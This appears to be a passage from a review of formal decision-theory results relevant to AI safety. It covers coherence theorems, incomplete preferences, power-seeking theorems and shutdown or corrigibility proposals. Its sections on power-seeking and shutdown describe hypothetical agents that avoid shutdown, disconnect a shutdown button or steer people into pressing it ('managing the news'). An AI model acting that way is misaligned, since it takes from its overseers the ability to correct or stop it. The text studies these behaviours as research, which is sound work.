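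An agent may still have reason to prefer one lottery to another even when their possible outcomes are incomparable. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Ann can't compare the contents of the two boxes however the coin falls, but the left box gives her the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases like this she must prefer the left box. The Caprice Rule gives the same result, because each of her utility functions ranks the left box higher.

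*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proved general versions of Thornley's claim for decision problems with finitely many steps, including those with uncertain events. An agent with gaps in its preferences can always avoid dominated plans if those preferences contain no cycle containing a strict preference, and if it compares whole plans and never follows one that it earlier ranked below another. Petersen also found that a simpler form of backward induction is not enough to guarantee this, as in Le Roux's example of a player with gaps in her preferences. Step 1 of the coherence argument is therefore false unless it assumes completeness.

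### A theorem about final outcomes

*A simple toy coherence theorem*, by Wentworth and Lorell, proves a coherence result without using trades or money pumps. A system moves deterministically between states for a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has value. A policy specifies a move for every state and time. If the system can go anywhere but always stays where it is, its policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, since it stays in x when it could move to y and stays in y when it could move to x. A policy's choice between x and y is inconsistent if it picks x over y in one situation and y over x in another. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only when all final states have equal value, and these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

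The word "exactly" is wrong under this definition. Suppose rooms 1, 2 and 3 form a ring with one-way doors, and the system can make one move, either staying or going to the next room. A policy of always staying picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, so it is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good. But the system can choose between any given pair of rooms from only one starting room, so the policy never reverses a choice. The proof rules out such cycles as another kind of inconsistent preference, but the definition doesn't include them. The theorem is true if the definition also counts cycles as inconsistent.

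The theorem's assumptions are a more serious limitation, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The proof fails if the system is unsure which state it is in. If earlier states can also have value, every policy is optimal for some values, since one can choose values that reward whatever the system does. The theorem therefore applies to systems that care mainly about distant outcomes, and anyone who uses it in an argument about AI still has to show that real systems care mainly about such outcomes.

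### Power-seeking theorems

Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the first formal theory of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in revised form in 2021). They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between finitely many states, knows which state it is in, and gets a reward that depends only on the state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

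Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most the agent can earn starting from s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

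The main results rest on a counting argument. Suppose a very patient agent can end up in any of four states and stay there, and one of the four is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. The agent goes to the state with the highest reward. That state is shutdown in 6 of the 24 assignments, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters.

Turner and colleagues proved only that an optimal agent avoids shutdown for at least half of the assignments of rewards to states. The bound comes from pairing each assignment in which shutdown is best with the one that swaps shutdown's reward with another state's. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the bound to three-quarters for an example with four such states. The share rises further when the agent has more places to go. They suggest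 that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The printed definition of power-seeking contains a small error. Under it, one action seeks more power than another if it leads to at least as much power on average, so every action seeks more power than itself. Either "at least as much" should be changed to "more", or the relation should have a name that allows ties.

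The disputes about these theorems concern their assumptions and what follows from them:

- Symmetric rewards. "Most" counts the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, or assumes a distribution that treats the states alike. Developers don't choose rewards that way. If an agent gets a reward only for shutting down, shutdown is optimal, and by the definition above it is also the state with the most power.
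- Patience. When rewards are random and γ is 0, the agent looks only at the next state, and a path that leads to many options is no more likely to be best than one that leads to few.
- Optimal policies. Real systems learn by training and need not find an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues left this for later work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, and the paper with Tadepalli covers any procedure whose choices one can redirect by changing its parameters in suitable ways.

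Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a broader objection. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish the third claim, an objection that would hold even if every line of the proofs had passed Lean's checks.

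Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models are unlikely to be dangerously misaligned. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. The refusal shows that the model can recognize the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

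### Shutdown theorems

Soares and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), asked how to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Their agent maximizes expected utility. It acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for when the button has been pressed and another for when it hasn't.

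Suppose the agent expects a utility of N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does, and the chance of a press is p. Its expected utility is pS + (1 − p)N. If N is 10 and S is 2, the agent loses by every increase in p, so it has a reason to prevent a press. One proposal is to compensate it by adding N − S to its utility after a press. Its expected utility is then

p(S + N − S) + (1 − p)N = N,

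which no longer depends directly on p.

The algebra is correct, but the resulting agent doesn't do everything its designers want. It has no reason to keep the button working, so it would disconnect the button if this saved even a little effort. It may also want people to press the button when things go badly. Suppose a project will be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. If a press is unrelated to the result, N is 5. If the agent arranges for people to press the button whenever the project fails, N is 10, because N counts only the cases without a press. The agent gains although the project is no better, which Soares and colleagues call "managing the news". Defining N as the utility the agent would get if something prevented a press avoids this problem, but still gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. They concluded that no proposal they had studied met all their requirements.

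Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves more generally that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. They will do so even if they must give up something they value, and more patient agents will give up more. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, so it prefers to keep running, prefers to shut down, or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option gives it a reason to interfere with the button. An agent with a preferential gap between shutting down now and shutting down later would have no such reason, so Thornley proposes training AI systems to have such gaps.

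The dispute about incomplete preferences matters for safety because agents with gaps in their preferences may not stay willing to shut down if they have a reason to fill those gaps. Wentworth and Lorell comment on the proposal, "So much for that idea". Petersen considers a related worry, that such an agent might gradually come to choose as if its preferences were complete. He compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. He also proves a limit on how far the agent's choices can fill the gaps in some cases where it doesn't know what choices lie ahead. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that, under Petersen's rule, the agent in effect fills its gaps all at once when it picks a plan.

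Thornley also concedes that an agent with a gap in its preferences may not bother to preserve the gap. An agent with complete preferences usually wants to keep them, because it would achieve less by its present standards if they changed. But an agent loses nothing by its present standards if a gap turns into a preference. One option he mentions is to train the agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but he writes that he wouldn't want to rely on this.
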